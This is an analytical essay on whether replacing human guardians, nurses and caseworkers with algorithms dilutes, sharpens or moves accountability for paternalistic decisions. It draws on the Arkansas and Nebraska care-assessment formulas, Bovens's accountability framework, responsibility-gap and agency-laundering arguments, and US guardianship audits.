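# Whether replacing human guardians with algorithms changes accountability for paternalistic decisions

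## What guardians decide and what it means to hold them to account

A paternalistic decision is one that somebody makes for another person's own good without needing their agreement. Guardians make such decisions for adults who cannot manage their own affairs. Social workers make them when they remove a child from a dangerous home, and care assessors do something similar when they decide how much help a disabled person gets each week. Courts, tribunals and professional bodies have long had ways to make these people explain their decisions. In recent decades, governments have handed part of the work to computer-run formulas and statistical scores. This raises the question of whether anyone is still accountable, in the sense of having to explain the decision to a body that can question it and do something about it.

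Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, moved to Arkansas in 2008 and joined a state programme that pays aides to help disabled people at home. The programme is part of Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. A nurse visited, asked about her daily life and gave her 56 hours of help a week, the most the programme allowed. In 2016 an assessor asked about the same things and typed the answers into a computer, and her allowance fell to 32 hours, although her condition had not improved. That year the state had merged two home-care programmes. It had also replaced its nurses' discretion over hours with an algorithm, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* (2018).

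If the nurse's number was wrong, Dobbs knew whom to ask. The nurse had judged the case herself and could explain her reasoning, and her superiors could tell her to reconsider. But state officials said this arrangement invited favouritism, and two nurses can disagree in good faith about one person's needs without either being able to prove the other wrong.

With the formula, more parties contributed to the decision. interRAI, an international network of health researchers, designed the scheme that sorts people into groups, a software contractor programmed it, and the state fixed the hours for each group. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid approved the merged programme on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with "an objective tool", according to Arkansas DHS's *Court Ordered Information*. In 2018 an official of that agency wrote that it would not approve "a subjective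 methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer for the recipients, replied that federal rules did not require an algorithm.

The rules filled about sixteen pages. A patient reader could in principle work through them, which is impossible with a nurse's judgment, but in practice few people could. According to *ARChoices*, a briefing by Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers represented the recipients, the director of the responsible state division and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm. The contractor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few, and an assessor visiting someone at home had no way of knowing about the error.

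### Deciding for another person's good

Philosophers disagree about what makes a decision paternalistic. Gerald Dworkin's widely used definition covers a state or an individual interfering with someone against their will, on the ground that the person will be better off or safer. Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, finds this too narrow because organisations can also be paternalistic, and so can a parent who offers dessert as a reward for finishing vegetables, even though the child welcomes the offer. He also finds it too broad because someone who improves your life only to win a bet about it is not treating you paternalistically.

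Other philosophers define paternalism by its motive. On Seana Shiffrin's account, which Barclay (2024) discusses in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, the paternalist substitutes her judgment for yours on a matter that is yours to settle. She can do this without interfering, for instance by refusing to help you build a bookcase because she thinks you should learn carpentry. Motive accounts are harder to apply when a formula produces the decision, because a formula has no motives. Any distrust of the affected person's judgment has to belong to the legislators and officials who adopted the formula, most of whom have never met that person. Defining paternalism by the purpose of the decision, as the opening sentence above does, avoids this difficulty because the purpose stays the same whether a nurse or a computer works out the answer.

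The law gives a guardian the power to decide for a person judged unable to decide alone. That power may cover where the person lives, what treatment they have and how their money is spent, and courts can widen or narrow it to fit the case. A guardian's authority comes from *parens patriae* (Latin for "parent of the country"), the doctrine that the government has an inherent power and duty to protect people who cannot look after their own welfare. *Clarifying Parens Patriae* (Dwyer, 2025) traces the doctrine's most plausible origin to seventeenth-century England, when the Court of Wards and Liveries lost its jurisdiction over children and the mentally incapable to the Court of Chancery. The Court of Wards had existed mainly to protect the Crown's income from land that such people inherited, while Chancery had a general charge to do justice to the king's subjects. The doctrine at first concerned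 property and the appointment of guardians, and later grew to cover abuse, neglect, schooling and medical care.

Dwyer contrasts this role with the state's "police power", under which the state acts for society as a whole and weighs one person's interests against another's. That power covers building roads as well as arresting people. A guardian may not weigh interests in this way. She owes a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in another person's interest and to account for how she did so. Dwyer argues that when the state makes a decision for someone that a competent adult would make for herself, it owes that person the same loyalty and may serve only that person's welfare. This is a normative argument for one of several conceptions that judges and scholars have used, although he thinks it matches how the law already treats adults who lack legal competence.

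Home care only partly fits this picture. Dobbs never had a guardian and could say what she needed. The state acted paternalistically by substituting its view of her needs for her own, but it was also deciding how to divide public money between her and others in the programme. Dwyer would call that allocation an exercise of police power. A care assessor is therefore responsible both to the person she assesses and for a budget. She owes that person nothing like a guardian's undivided loyalty, so findings about assessors do not automatically hold for guardians.

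### The step between the rule and the person

A guardian decides according to either the person's *best interests* or *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what the person would have chosen if able to decide. Statutes increasingly require guardians to consult the person's wishes under either standard. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires decision-makers to find out the person's past and present wishes and feelings. A 2019 law in the Australian state of Victoria requires them to give effect to the person's will and preferences unless that would cause serious harm, as Barclay sets out.

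Someone who consults a person's wishes before deciding for them is still in charge of the decision. Barclay illustrates this with two cases from the philosopher Daniel Groll. Bob and Carl both refuse a feeding tube. Bob is competent, so his surgeon must follow his refusal. Carl lacks the capacity to make medical decisions, so his surgeon weighs the harm of going without the tube against the distress of forcing it on him, and concludes that he is better off if she respects his refusal. Both men get what they want, but Carl's surgeon made the decision for him and has to answer for it. Many disability advocates want to replace decisions like hers with *supported decision-making*, in which helpers explain the options and the person makes the final decision.

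Neither standard settles what the surgeon should do about Carl. Someone has to find out what he fears, guess how he would respond to the tube and judge how much that should count. The *interpreting official* is the person who works out what the rules and the individual's interests require in a particular case, and much of her evidence is never recorded on a form. *Benefits slashed*, a Flatwater Free Press report from Nebraska, describes Doug, a 45-year-old who uses a wheelchair and cannot speak. He goes bowling every Monday, and his face lights up each time an aide guides his arms to push the ball down the lane. Anyone deciding what Doug would choose has to start from evidence like this. Substituted judgment is harder still for people who have never had capacity, because there are no earlier decisions to extrapolate from.

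States have always settled some matters for vulnerable people by general rule and others case by case. Dwyer points out that a rule and an individual decision can have exactly the same content. For example, a legal presumption makes most newborns the children of the woman who bore them, while adoption requires a court decision. Governments choose between the two largely for efficiency, depending on how common the deciding facts are and how easy they are to establish. Whoever sets care by formula assumes that the facts that matter about someone like Doug are easy to establish.

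Since July 2025, Nebraska has used tools from interRAI to set budgets for people with developmental disabilities. The state's Department of Health and Human Services described the procedure to the legislature in its *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026). An assessor reads the person's records and interviews them, their family and their carers. The assessor then scores a standard list of items, using a three-day period for things that happen often and seven or thirty days for things that happen less regularly. An algorithm places the person in a group with similar needs. Each group has a *case-mix index*, which compares the resources its members are likely to need with those of the average participant, so 1.0 is average and 1.3 means 30% more. The state compares the index with its thresholds to assign a budget tier. The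 person's goals and preferences shape the plan for spending that budget.

People still use judgment in this system, but at other points. The assessor has to decide whether a bad week is typical, and the department has written manuals so that assessors interpret items more consistently. Someone also had to choose the thresholds. The research group Upturn, which obtained records on eligibility algorithms from five jurisdictions including Nebraska, argues in *Calculated Need* that such algorithms are "subjective political tools that vary across states". A supervisor reviews every assessment that lowers someone's tier. The department says she checks that the answers are accurate and documented and that the assessor followed procedure, but it does not mention checking whether the resulting budget is enough for the person.

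By May 2026 the department had approved 4,570 renewal assessments under the new tool. They left 53% of people in the same tier, moved 24% up and 17% down. Under the previous tool, between 2018 and 2024, 77% stayed in the same tier, 12.5% moved up and 10% moved down. Nebraska DHHS concludes that the outcomes are not materially different, which is a generous reading. Its better argument is that a team that included the disabled person, any guardian and the care provider used to decide whether a new assessment was necessary, and none of them had a reason to ask for one when needs had fallen. Now the department reassesses everyone every year, so some overdue reductions were bound to appear. The figures don't distinguish these reductions from cases where a person's needs stayed the same and only the score changed.

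### What accountability requires

The definition of accountability that fits these cases best comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*, the body that receives the account. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the everyday use of the word as a compliment, which Bovens calls accountability as a virtue in *Two Concepts of Accountability* and distinguishes from accountability as a mechanism. A department can be well-meaning and open without having to answer to anyone.

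Transparency and consultation do not meet the definition. Publishing a formula's source code helps a forum but does not create one, because nobody in particular has to read the code or is able to demand a reply. Consulting disabled people before a change gives them influence over policy, whereas accountability concerns what someone has already done. Bovens is less strict about consequences. He avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still get people compensated, often because a parliament puts pressure on the minister after reading their reports.

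Bovens describes at least five kinds of accountability forum: elected politicians and the voters and media behind them; courts; auditors, inspectors and ombudsmen; professional peers; and interest groups or clients. A nurse who sets care hours can face most of these, including discipline by her own profession. Software doesn't belong to a profession that could discipline it, and the engineers and researchers who develop it rarely belong to one that would hear a complaint about a care budget.

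Forums also face what political theorists call the *problem of many hands*. So many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders cannot tell who did what. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, its head, any member it chooses, or each person in proportion to their contribution. Bovens considers the proportionate approach the most morally defensible, but it requires tracing each contribution. The Arkansas case shows how hard this is when the contributors include a contractor, a research network and a federal agency. Some philosophers go further and argue that automation can leave a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions of responsibility.

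People use "accountability" for four things that can come apart, and all four were visible in Nebraska during 2026.

Answerability is the duty to explain. State law required the department to report on its tool to two legislative committees and to the Public Counsel, Nebraska's ombudsman. A state law passed the same year led to the manuals for assessors, so the legislature could act as well as receive reports.

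Legal liability is exposure to court orders or damages. In May, Nicholas Bessey, a disabled Nebraskan, sued the department with the backing of four nonprofits. According to Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with disabilities backed by four nonprofits sues state* (2026), he wants the court to stop the state from using its current process until that process complies with state law and constitutional due process.

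People can assign blame publicly without any procedure. In October the Disability Alliance of Nebraska asked the governor to replace two top health and human services officials, as Reyes (2026) reported in *Nebraska disability advocates call for major change to DHHS over assessment frustrations*. Such blame can fall on people who never scored an assessment and miss those who set the thresholds.

Redress means putting things right for the person harmed, which is separate from correcting the rule that caused the harm. A system can be decent at redress and still be very bad at correcting its rules. People who lose home care under Medicaid can appeal to a hearing, but Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out that a successful appeal leaves the algorithm unchanged, so the next person has to appeal against the same fault. A nurse whose decision is overturned may at least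 decide differently at her next visit.

### Three kinds of system

Eligibility formulas, like those in Arkansas and Nebraska, are fixed rules that turn answers about a person into a benefit, a budget or a level of care. The same answers should always give the same result, so a forum with access to the rules can rerun a calculation and establish that it was wrong. But rerunning the calculation will not show whether the rules suit the person.

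In child protection, a typical risk score uses past records to estimate the chance that a child reported to the authorities will later enter foster care. A worker sees the score before deciding whether to investigate. That decision is paternalistic towards the child, though the parents may feel it most. A single score is very hard to prove wrong. If the model gives a child a 15% chance of removal, that estimate could be right whether she is removed or stays safely at home. Errors show up only across many families, so an individual family's complaint is a poor way to find them.

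Debt and fraud detection systems compare records to find people who may have been overpaid. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's yearly income across fortnights and demanded repayment of the supposed excess. Such systems are not paternalistic, because the government is recovering its own money and no one claims that the debtor benefits. They are relevant here only because they show who is held accountable once the interpreting official is gone, which public inquiries have documented in unusual detail. They cannot show what happens to a fiduciary duty, because the government owed no such duty to the people it pursued.

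### Five questions for any decision-maker

Bovens's definition and the difference between redress and correction lead to five questions that anyone can ask about a guardian, whether it is a nurse or a formula.

1. Who decided? In Arkansas before 2016 the answer was a nurse. Afterwards it had to include the people who designed the groups, programmed the software, set the hours and insisted on an objective tool.
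2. Who must explain? Someone needs both the duty to explain and enough understanding to do it. The Arkansas officials who testified had the duty.
3. Can the forum check the reasons? A court can question a nurse and read her notes. With a formula it needs the rules, the person's answers and usually an expert, and with a risk score it needs data on many other people as well.
4. Who can change the result? This covers the power to override a single result, meaning the legal and practical ability to replace it with another, and also the power to change the rule for everyone.
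5. Who bears the consequences? A disabled person with too few hours bears them at once, whatever any forum later decides. An official or a contractor bears them only if some forum reaches that far, so the answer has to keep apart those who suffer from a wrong result and those who pay a price for having produced it.

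## The arguments that responsibility is diluted, sharpened or moved

When a nurse sets someone's hours of care, it is fairly clear who decided, who must explain and who can change the result. Writers on automation disagree about what happens when a formula sets the hours instead. Some think responsibility becomes too diluted for anyone to answer for the decision. Others think it becomes easier to assign, because someone wrote the rule and a court can check it. Still others think it moves to the people who design the software.

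*Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation stating that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. The premise is sound. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) explain in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that penalties work on people because people mind losing their job, liberty or standing, whereas an operator can delete or rewrite anything in a computer system that might serve the same function. But the slide's conclusion follows only if no human remains who can answer for what the computer produces, which is what those who argue that responsibility is diluted try to show.

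### Harm that nobody could have foreseen

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its standard form:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to act on them.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.
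3. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control, and it would be unfair to hold anybody responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can truthfully say that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

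By his own account, this argument does not cover eligibility formulas. In a conventional program, he writes, "Errors are always errors of the programmer, not errors of the program", and someone can always find and fix them. For ordinary machines, he holds the operator responsible when the machine works as specified and the manufacturer responsible when it does not. Under that division, a contractor who miscodes a diagnosis is responsible for the error, and a state that specified too few hours is responsible for that decision.

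Risk scores are a harder case because developers derive them from past records and cannot say in advance which families a score will misjudge. If the weights stay the same between updates, though, an agency can measure how often the score is wrong before using it. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because a low error rate guarantees nothing about a particular case. He is right about that, but an agency that acts on a score has chosen to accept its error rate and can be asked why. Matthias nearly concedes this when he allows that the manufacturer in his lift example might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He sets this aside as "a different point", but it is the main point when a government adopts a risk score.

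Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the one in *culpability*, or deserved blame. In the other three, people may become less able to explain their actions to one another, officials may be unable to explain decisions to a public forum, and engineers may fail to recognise or act on their duty to prevent harm. The gap in public explanation matters most for care and benefits, and it does not require a machine that learns. It can open when a government buys a system from a company that will not disclose how the system works, or when data passes through so many agencies that a citizen cannot find out who introduced a mistake.

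Groups of people produce responsibility gaps even without a computer. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) define a gap as the set of outcomes for which no single participant is responsible. They prove that when everyone has full information, a collective procedure avoids gaps only if it is an "elected dictatorship", roughly one that gives one member the final say. Guardianship comes close to this because a court picks one person to decide, but a meeting of a dozen professionals about a child at risk does not, with or without a risk score.

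Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but are not much troubled by them. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, note that society tolerates occasional bridge collapses when everyone took reasonable care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that lawyers are arguing about whether anyone can set comparable standards of care for AI. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring go further and find some reason to welcome gaps, because being responsible for wrongdoing can itself be bad for a person. A caseworker who wrongly separates a child from her parents may carry that responsibility for life. Sparing her this has some value, but the family still needs an explanation and a remedy, whether or not anyone deserves blame.

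### Hiding behind the system

It is also possible that somebody remains responsible and uses the system to avoid explaining themselves. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call this *agency laundering*, an idea they first published in 2019. Their model case involves no technology. The chair of a university department wants to scrap a subject but fears the anger of those who teach it. She appoints a committee whose members she knows will scrap it, and tells the teachers that the committee decided. By their definition, people launder their agency when they

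- are morally responsible for some matter,
- give another person, body or process a part in causing what happens,
- present that other party as neutral, reliable or otherwise fit for the job,
- obscure their own part by doing so, and
- as a result fail to account properly for what happened.

The failure to account makes it laundering. Another chair might appoint the same committee because she believes in departmental democracy. She could foresee the result just as well, but she would only have to explain why she set up the committee, and she could do that honestly.

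Their main public-sector case is the Houston school district, which used a statistical score called EVAAS in deciding which teachers to dismiss. The district defended the score as a reliable measure of students' progress, but that is different from measuring how much the teacher contributed to it. The American Statistical Association pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on the test scores that such models use. Rechecking one teacher's score would have meant recalculating everyone's, which was very expensive. Dismissed teachers were told that they were ineffective, when the honest explanation was that the district had chosen to dismiss people based on a poor measure of effectiveness.

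Rubel and colleagues contrast this with *Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computed risk score when sentencing but required them to support the sentence with independent reasons. The judge therefore still has to explain the sentence, though Rubel and colleagues admit that a judge might be inventing reasons for a conclusion the score had already suggested.

Strictly speaking, laundering does not dilute responsibility. The Houston district was as responsible as it would have been without the score, but its teachers had lost much of their ability to make it explain itself. This makes the charge of laundering easier to test than Matthias's. If an official is asked why a person with cerebral palsy gets 32 hours of care and defends the number on grounds of need or cost, even badly, the agency is not laundering. It probably is if the only answer is that the assessment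 produced the number. Rubel and colleagues add that officials who plead a responsibility gap may also be laundering. They leave open whether someone can launder by accident, which matters in public agencies because staff who call a tool objective may well believe it.

### Blame for the nearest person

Laundering draws attention away from people and towards a system, whereas *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes blame moving from a system to a person. A moral crumple zone is a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the system and leaves the operator with the blame.

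She argues that automation leaves the operator in a visible position but removes much of what they would need to understand or steer the process. When something goes wrong, reporters and investigators look first at whoever was at the controls, so the operator attracts more of the blame than the designers and managers. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a headline. It emerged later that managers had put up with weeks of trouble from a clogged pipe and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

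Elish chose her cases to illustrate the pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. Experiments are a better guide to whom the public blames. Elish's cases are also accidents that unfolded quickly and that the operators made worse. A care assessor has more time, and her own mistakes are rarely catastrophic. The comparison fits best where she must deliver a result she cannot change, as in Australian aged care since assessors lost the power to override the formula. She may be the only person connected with the decision whom the family ever meets.

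### Too many decisions to check

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues, more radically, that responsibility may never arise at all. The paper is about organisations that deploy large numbers of software agents, but it extends the analysis to any setting where a machine produces decisions in bulk and a person must approve each one. If decisions arrive much faster than the approver can check them, she has to rely on automated checks, however careful she is. Suppose a system issues 400 care budgets a day and an official can properly examine 20. She signs the other 380 without being able to judge them. Training her to trust the computer less would not help, because she would still not have time to examine them.

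This argument is convincing about the official who signs, but it does not excuse the manager who decided that one person should sign for 400 budgets a day, because the manager had time to think about that decision. Agencies can also choose what to check. In Nebraska, for example, a supervisor reviews every reduction.

### What a written rule makes easier

The opposite argument, that automation sharpens responsibility, starts from how human officials used their discretion. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe the officials who once awarded student grants in the Netherlands. They knew many of the students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. They also decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone who could afford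 a car could pay for his own education. A student who suspected this kind of reasoning would have struggled to prove it.

A caseworker's real reasons may appear nowhere, and she may not be fully aware of them herself. A formula's reasons are written rules that treat like cases alike, and a forum can rerun them. The agency can also identify who wrote and approved them. On this argument, a forum can call the people who wrote a formula to account more precisely than it could call caseworkers.

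Langford (2020), in *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, defends part of this view. He argues that human decision-making is also a "black box", shaped by bias, laziness and error, and that critics should compare the dangers of machines with those of people. He discusses a well-known scandal in Ontario, where benefits software made 1,132 eligibility errors affecting payments worth US$101 million. Langford had difficulty finding the same problem in later reports by the province's auditor, and he asks whether the government fixed the software. If it did, it made a correction that no government could make to hundreds of caseworkers at once.

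Each part of the argument needs qualifying. Two people can give the same answers to a questionnaire but differ in something it leaves out, and then treating them alike is a mistake. Rerunning a calculation cannot show whether its rules are good. Identifying who wrote a formula may, as in Arkansas, lead to several organisations that can each blame the others.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much depends on the forum. Suppose 100,000 people need a decision about home care. In one system, 200 caseworkers decide 500 cases each and get 8% wrong, for various reasons. In the other, a formula gets 4% wrong, always because its designers left out one medical condition. In both systems, 2% of the people wronged appeal, nobody else does, and the tribunal upholds every appeal.

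| | 200 caseworkers | One formula |
|---|---|---|
| People wronged | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Appeals | 160 | 80 |
| Average appeals per caseworker or formula | 0.8 | 80 |
| Causes of the errors | Many | One |
| Still wronged if the tribunal corrects single cases only | 7,840 | 3,920 |
| Still wronged if a forum can also have the rule corrected | 7,840 | 0 |

Nobody reading the 160 appeals against the caseworkers would see a pattern, or even be able to identify a bad caseworker. A caseworker who got 30% of her cases wrong would make 150 errors and face about three appeals, but about nine of her ordinary colleagues would also face three or more by chance.

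The 80 appeals against the formula share a cause. Once someone finds it, one correction can fix all 4,000 cases, but a tribunal that can decide only the case before it will help at most 80 people. Even then, fewer people remain wronged than under the caseworkers, but only because the formula in this invented example is more accurate, which is separate from accountability. If both arrangements had the same error rate and the tribunal could correct only single cases, the formula's advantage would disappear.

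Repeated assessments make an uncorrected formula look worse. Suppose the agency reassesses everyone each year and the caseworkers' errors fall at random. The caseworkers would wrongly assess about 640 people two years running and about 51 three years running. The formula would wrongly assess the same 4,000 people every year, including the 80 who had already won their appeals.

A written rule sharpens accountability only if someone sees the complaints together. If 80 appeals are split evenly among 40 judges, each judge sees two, among a great deal of other work. Langford describes how advocacy groups set up a website during Australia's Robodebt scandal that automated complaints and served as a platform for organising.

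The rules also have to be public, and an omission is especially hard to find without them. The form has no box for the missing condition, so it may not appear in any of the 80 files, and an appellant who reruns the calculation will get the same answer as the agency. She needs the full list of what the formula counts and someone to explain why the list is what it is.

Agencies may be tempted to offer her something easier, a *counterfactual explanation*, which tells a person what would have had to be different for the result to change. For example, she might learn that she would have qualified for more hours if she had needed help with washing. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that such explanations help people pursue their own aims but make them dependent on the state, because the explanations take the rule as given. She imagines a child protection tool that tells parents what they must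 change to get their child back. They would have little choice but to obey, even if the instructions made no sense to them. Pamuk wants governments to give a *system-level justification* instead, explaining in terms the public can understand why the system distributes benefits and burdens as it does. In the invented example, officials would have to defend their list of conditions in public, and somebody whose condition was missing could ask why.

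Even then, some forum must be able to change the rule or put real pressure on those who can. A legislature can do this, and so can a court with power over the policy as well as the individual case.

### Where the discretion goes

Whoever drew up that list of conditions made a decision about 4,000 people without meeting any of them. Bovens and Zouridis trace how discretion passes to the people who write such conditions. They start with the *street-level bureaucrat*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for an official who deals with people directly and has substantial discretion over their cases. In a *screen-level bureaucracy*, this official still meets the public but works through electronic forms and decision trees. In a *system-level bureaucracy*, software handles nearly all the decisions, and system analysts and software designers matter most. The administration of Dutch student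 grants began to change in the mid-1960s, when computers took over storing records and printing decisions. As the computers took on more tasks, the agency had to formalise more of the assessment.

The argument that responsibility moves starts with the questions that laws leave open, which someone must settle before anyone can decide a case. If the caseworker no longer settles them, the designer must. The older controls on discretion that Bovens and Zouridis list include a superior's signature, internal legal review, objection procedures and appeals to a court. These controls mostly start from an individual decision, so they rarely reach a programmer's choice between two readings of an ambiguous clause. Accountability can therefore fall even though just as many people are responsible as before.

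Bovens and Zouridis examine student grants and traffic fines, which suit automation because they depend on facts such as income and speed. Care needs are harder to record, so assessors keep some discretion at street level. Fest, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, looked for discretion that had moved to data specialists in the Netherlands Police. The specialists exercised discretion and were aware of public values, but this awareness often did not lead to responsible practice, and they used various arguments to distance themselves. Police analysts do different work from benefit programmers, but the study suggests that discretion can move without a matching sense of responsibility.

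Danielle Citron, an American legal scholar, analysed the legal consequences in 2008 under the name *technological due process*. American law protects people by giving them notice and a hearing in individual decisions, and by requiring agencies to consult the public before making general rules. Programmers who translate policy into code can alter the policy, and their version then binds everyone as a rule would, without public consultation. A person who challenges the result gets a hearing about her own case, which may never examine the code. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) summarises Citron's 2021 work with Ryan Calo, which argues that agencies now also make rules by revising a model and may leave courts too thin a record to review.

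*When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) gives two examples. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the option to recommend "release" from its risk assessment software, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases. The Social Security Administration requires its disability examiners to use eCAT, a program that also generates the official explanation of each decision. The agency once updated eCAT to stop examiners from basing a decision on a particular rule, without amending the regulation. If the software blocks a line of reasoning, the explanation omits it, and a judge has no reason to ask why it is missing.

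The immigration example is stronger, as Talbert acknowledges, because an entire outcome disappeared. The Social Security update was meant to prevent examiners from using the rule by accident, so it may have stopped mistakes without changing policy. Agencies can also reply that software merely organises their procedures, which American law exempts from public consultation. Talbert would require agencies to consider consultation only for major changes to compulsory systems that limit reasoning that the law allows and shape the record courts see.

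Replacing nurses' decisions with a formula can increase accountability to politicians while reducing accountability to the person affected. A legislature can question the head of a department about one formula far more easily than it can supervise 200 nurses. But a disabled person who could argue with her nurse is unlikely ever to meet the formula's designer.

### What a formula cannot owe

Guardianship raises a further objection. A guardian owes one person loyalty and attention to her particular circumstances. Designers set a formula's rules before they know anything about her, with a whole population and usually a budget in mind. A formula cannot be loyal to anyone, so replacing a guardian with one would end the duty by leaving nothing that could perform it.

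One reply is that the guardian or agency still owes the duty and the formula is only a tool. A guardian who plans someone's spending with a computer program must still account to the court for the money. Schmitz and Bryson defend a general version of this reply. They argue that public bodies must assign every responsibility to people because computer systems cannot be held accountable. When responsibility seems to disappear into a system, which they call an "ethics sink", they attribute this to a choice someone made in designing the technology or the institution. They would let officials rely on systems whose inner workings nobody fully understands, as long as the officials can check that the results are right.

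This settles who owes the duty, but somebody still has to perform it. If nobody at an agency looks at the person, the agency has breached its duty of attention, and a court can do more about a breach than about a gap in responsibility. How much the duty requires then depends on what the court accepts as performance. If applying the formula correctly is enough, nobody has to look at the person.

Schmitz and Bryson also take seriously a worry about replacing many officials with one system. Human officials differ in temperament, and some political theorists think public services benefit because lenient and strict officials correct one another. Kate Vredenburgh, whom they discuss, compares AI systems to just one type, the indifferent official. Someone like Doug, the Nebraskan bowler who cannot speak, depends on meeting a person who notices what he enjoys, and with human assessors he at least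 has another chance when the next one visits.

The objection applies most clearly to guardians, and to the state when it takes a guardian's place for a child. It is weaker for home-care budgets, because assessors never owed anyone undivided loyalty. It also depends on comparing the formula with a guardian who does her job. A guardian who never visits gives the person no more attention than a formula does, and she may leave fewer written records for a court to examine.

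## How human guardians and caseworkers are held to account in practice

Whether an algorithm weakens accountability depends on how much accountability there was before. In principle, a guardian is accountable to a court from the day it appoints her. Since 2024, however, auditors in several American states have found that courts and regulators often fail to enforce guardianship rules.

### From appointment to repayment

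A guardianship starts with a hearing. According to the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Guardianship of Adults* (2025), a Minnesota judge must find clear and convincing evidence that an adult cannot make personal decisions or meet basic needs, even with help, and that no less restrictive option would be enough. The judge then names a guardian and sets out the guardian's powers. Many states distinguish a guardian of the person, who decides matters such as housing and treatment, from a guardian of the estate or conservator, who manages money.

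Courts often require a guardian who will manage money to obtain a bond, under which an insurer covers losses she causes and can then recover them from her. In Texas, a guardian has 30 days to file an inventory of what the person under guardianship owns and must account for the money every year, according to the Texas State Auditor's Office's *The Guardianship Program at the Office of Court Administration* (2024). In New York, court-appointed examiners must review each report within 30 days of filing, under a statute published by the New York State Senate. A court can remove a guardian who breaches her duties and can also *surcharge* her, which means ordering her to repay the losses with her own money.

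These steps depend on each other. Suppose an inventory lists $200,000, and the first annual account shows $20,000 of income and $50,000 of spending. The examiner knows that $170,000 should be left and can ask for the bank statements. Without the inventory, the examiner would have no starting figure, and a guardian could take money before the first account without anyone noticing.

Personal decisions are much harder to check than financial ones. A guardian of the person files an annual report on the person's well-being, but no calculation can show whether a nursing home was the right place to live. Minnesota's court administration regularly audits conservators but has no equivalent review for guardians of the person.

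### What auditors found

Nobody knows how many American guardians abuse their position. *Guardianships* (2010), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 20 closed cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. In a Missouri case, a guardian who had been a taxi driver embezzled more than $640,000 from an 87-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease, whom county workers found living in the guardian's filthy basement. Courts had failed to supervise the guardian in 12 of the 20 cases. GAO investigators also invented two applicants, one with a dead person's Social Security number, and both passed the certification checks for guardians in the states where they applied.

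The investigators picked cases that ended in a finding of guilt or liability, so their results cannot show how common abuse is. Six years later, GAO's *Elder Abuse* (2016) still described the extent of abuse as unknown, because courts lacked reliable figures even for the number of guardians.

The newer audits are simpler and measure whether guardians report to the court and what happens if they don't. Minnesota's auditors read 62 case files and found that guardians had filed 74 of 260 annual reports by the due date. Another 69 arrived within the 30-day grace period that the courts allow. The remaining 45% came later or were missing.

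State law requires the court to summon any guardian whose report is more than 60 days overdue. Courts did this for 8 of the 50 reports that arrived more than 60 days late. One guardian in the 62 cases lost the position for poor performance. In another case, the court issued two summonses and then a warrant for the guardian's arrest. Seventeen months after the due date, the guardian had not filed the report or been arrested, and was still in sole charge of the person's care.

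Court staff said one practical reason for this leniency is that a judge who removes a guardian may not find a replacement. Removal, the court's most serious penalty, can therefore leave the person it is meant to protect without a guardian.

Complaints do not reliably lead to action either. Between July 2022 and June 2024, a pilot scheme in Minnesota's court administration received 245 complaints about guardians, and its investigator upheld complaints against 16 guardians of adults. Judges took clear action in four of those cases and had already dealt with the problem in five. In the other seven, the judge did nothing or the file showed no response. One of the 16 guardians had pleaded guilty in 2021 to financially exploiting a vulnerable adult. By November 2023 this guardian had resigned from every case but was still the appointed guardian of seven people. In February 2025 the court had still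 not removed the guardian from the case that prompted the complaints.

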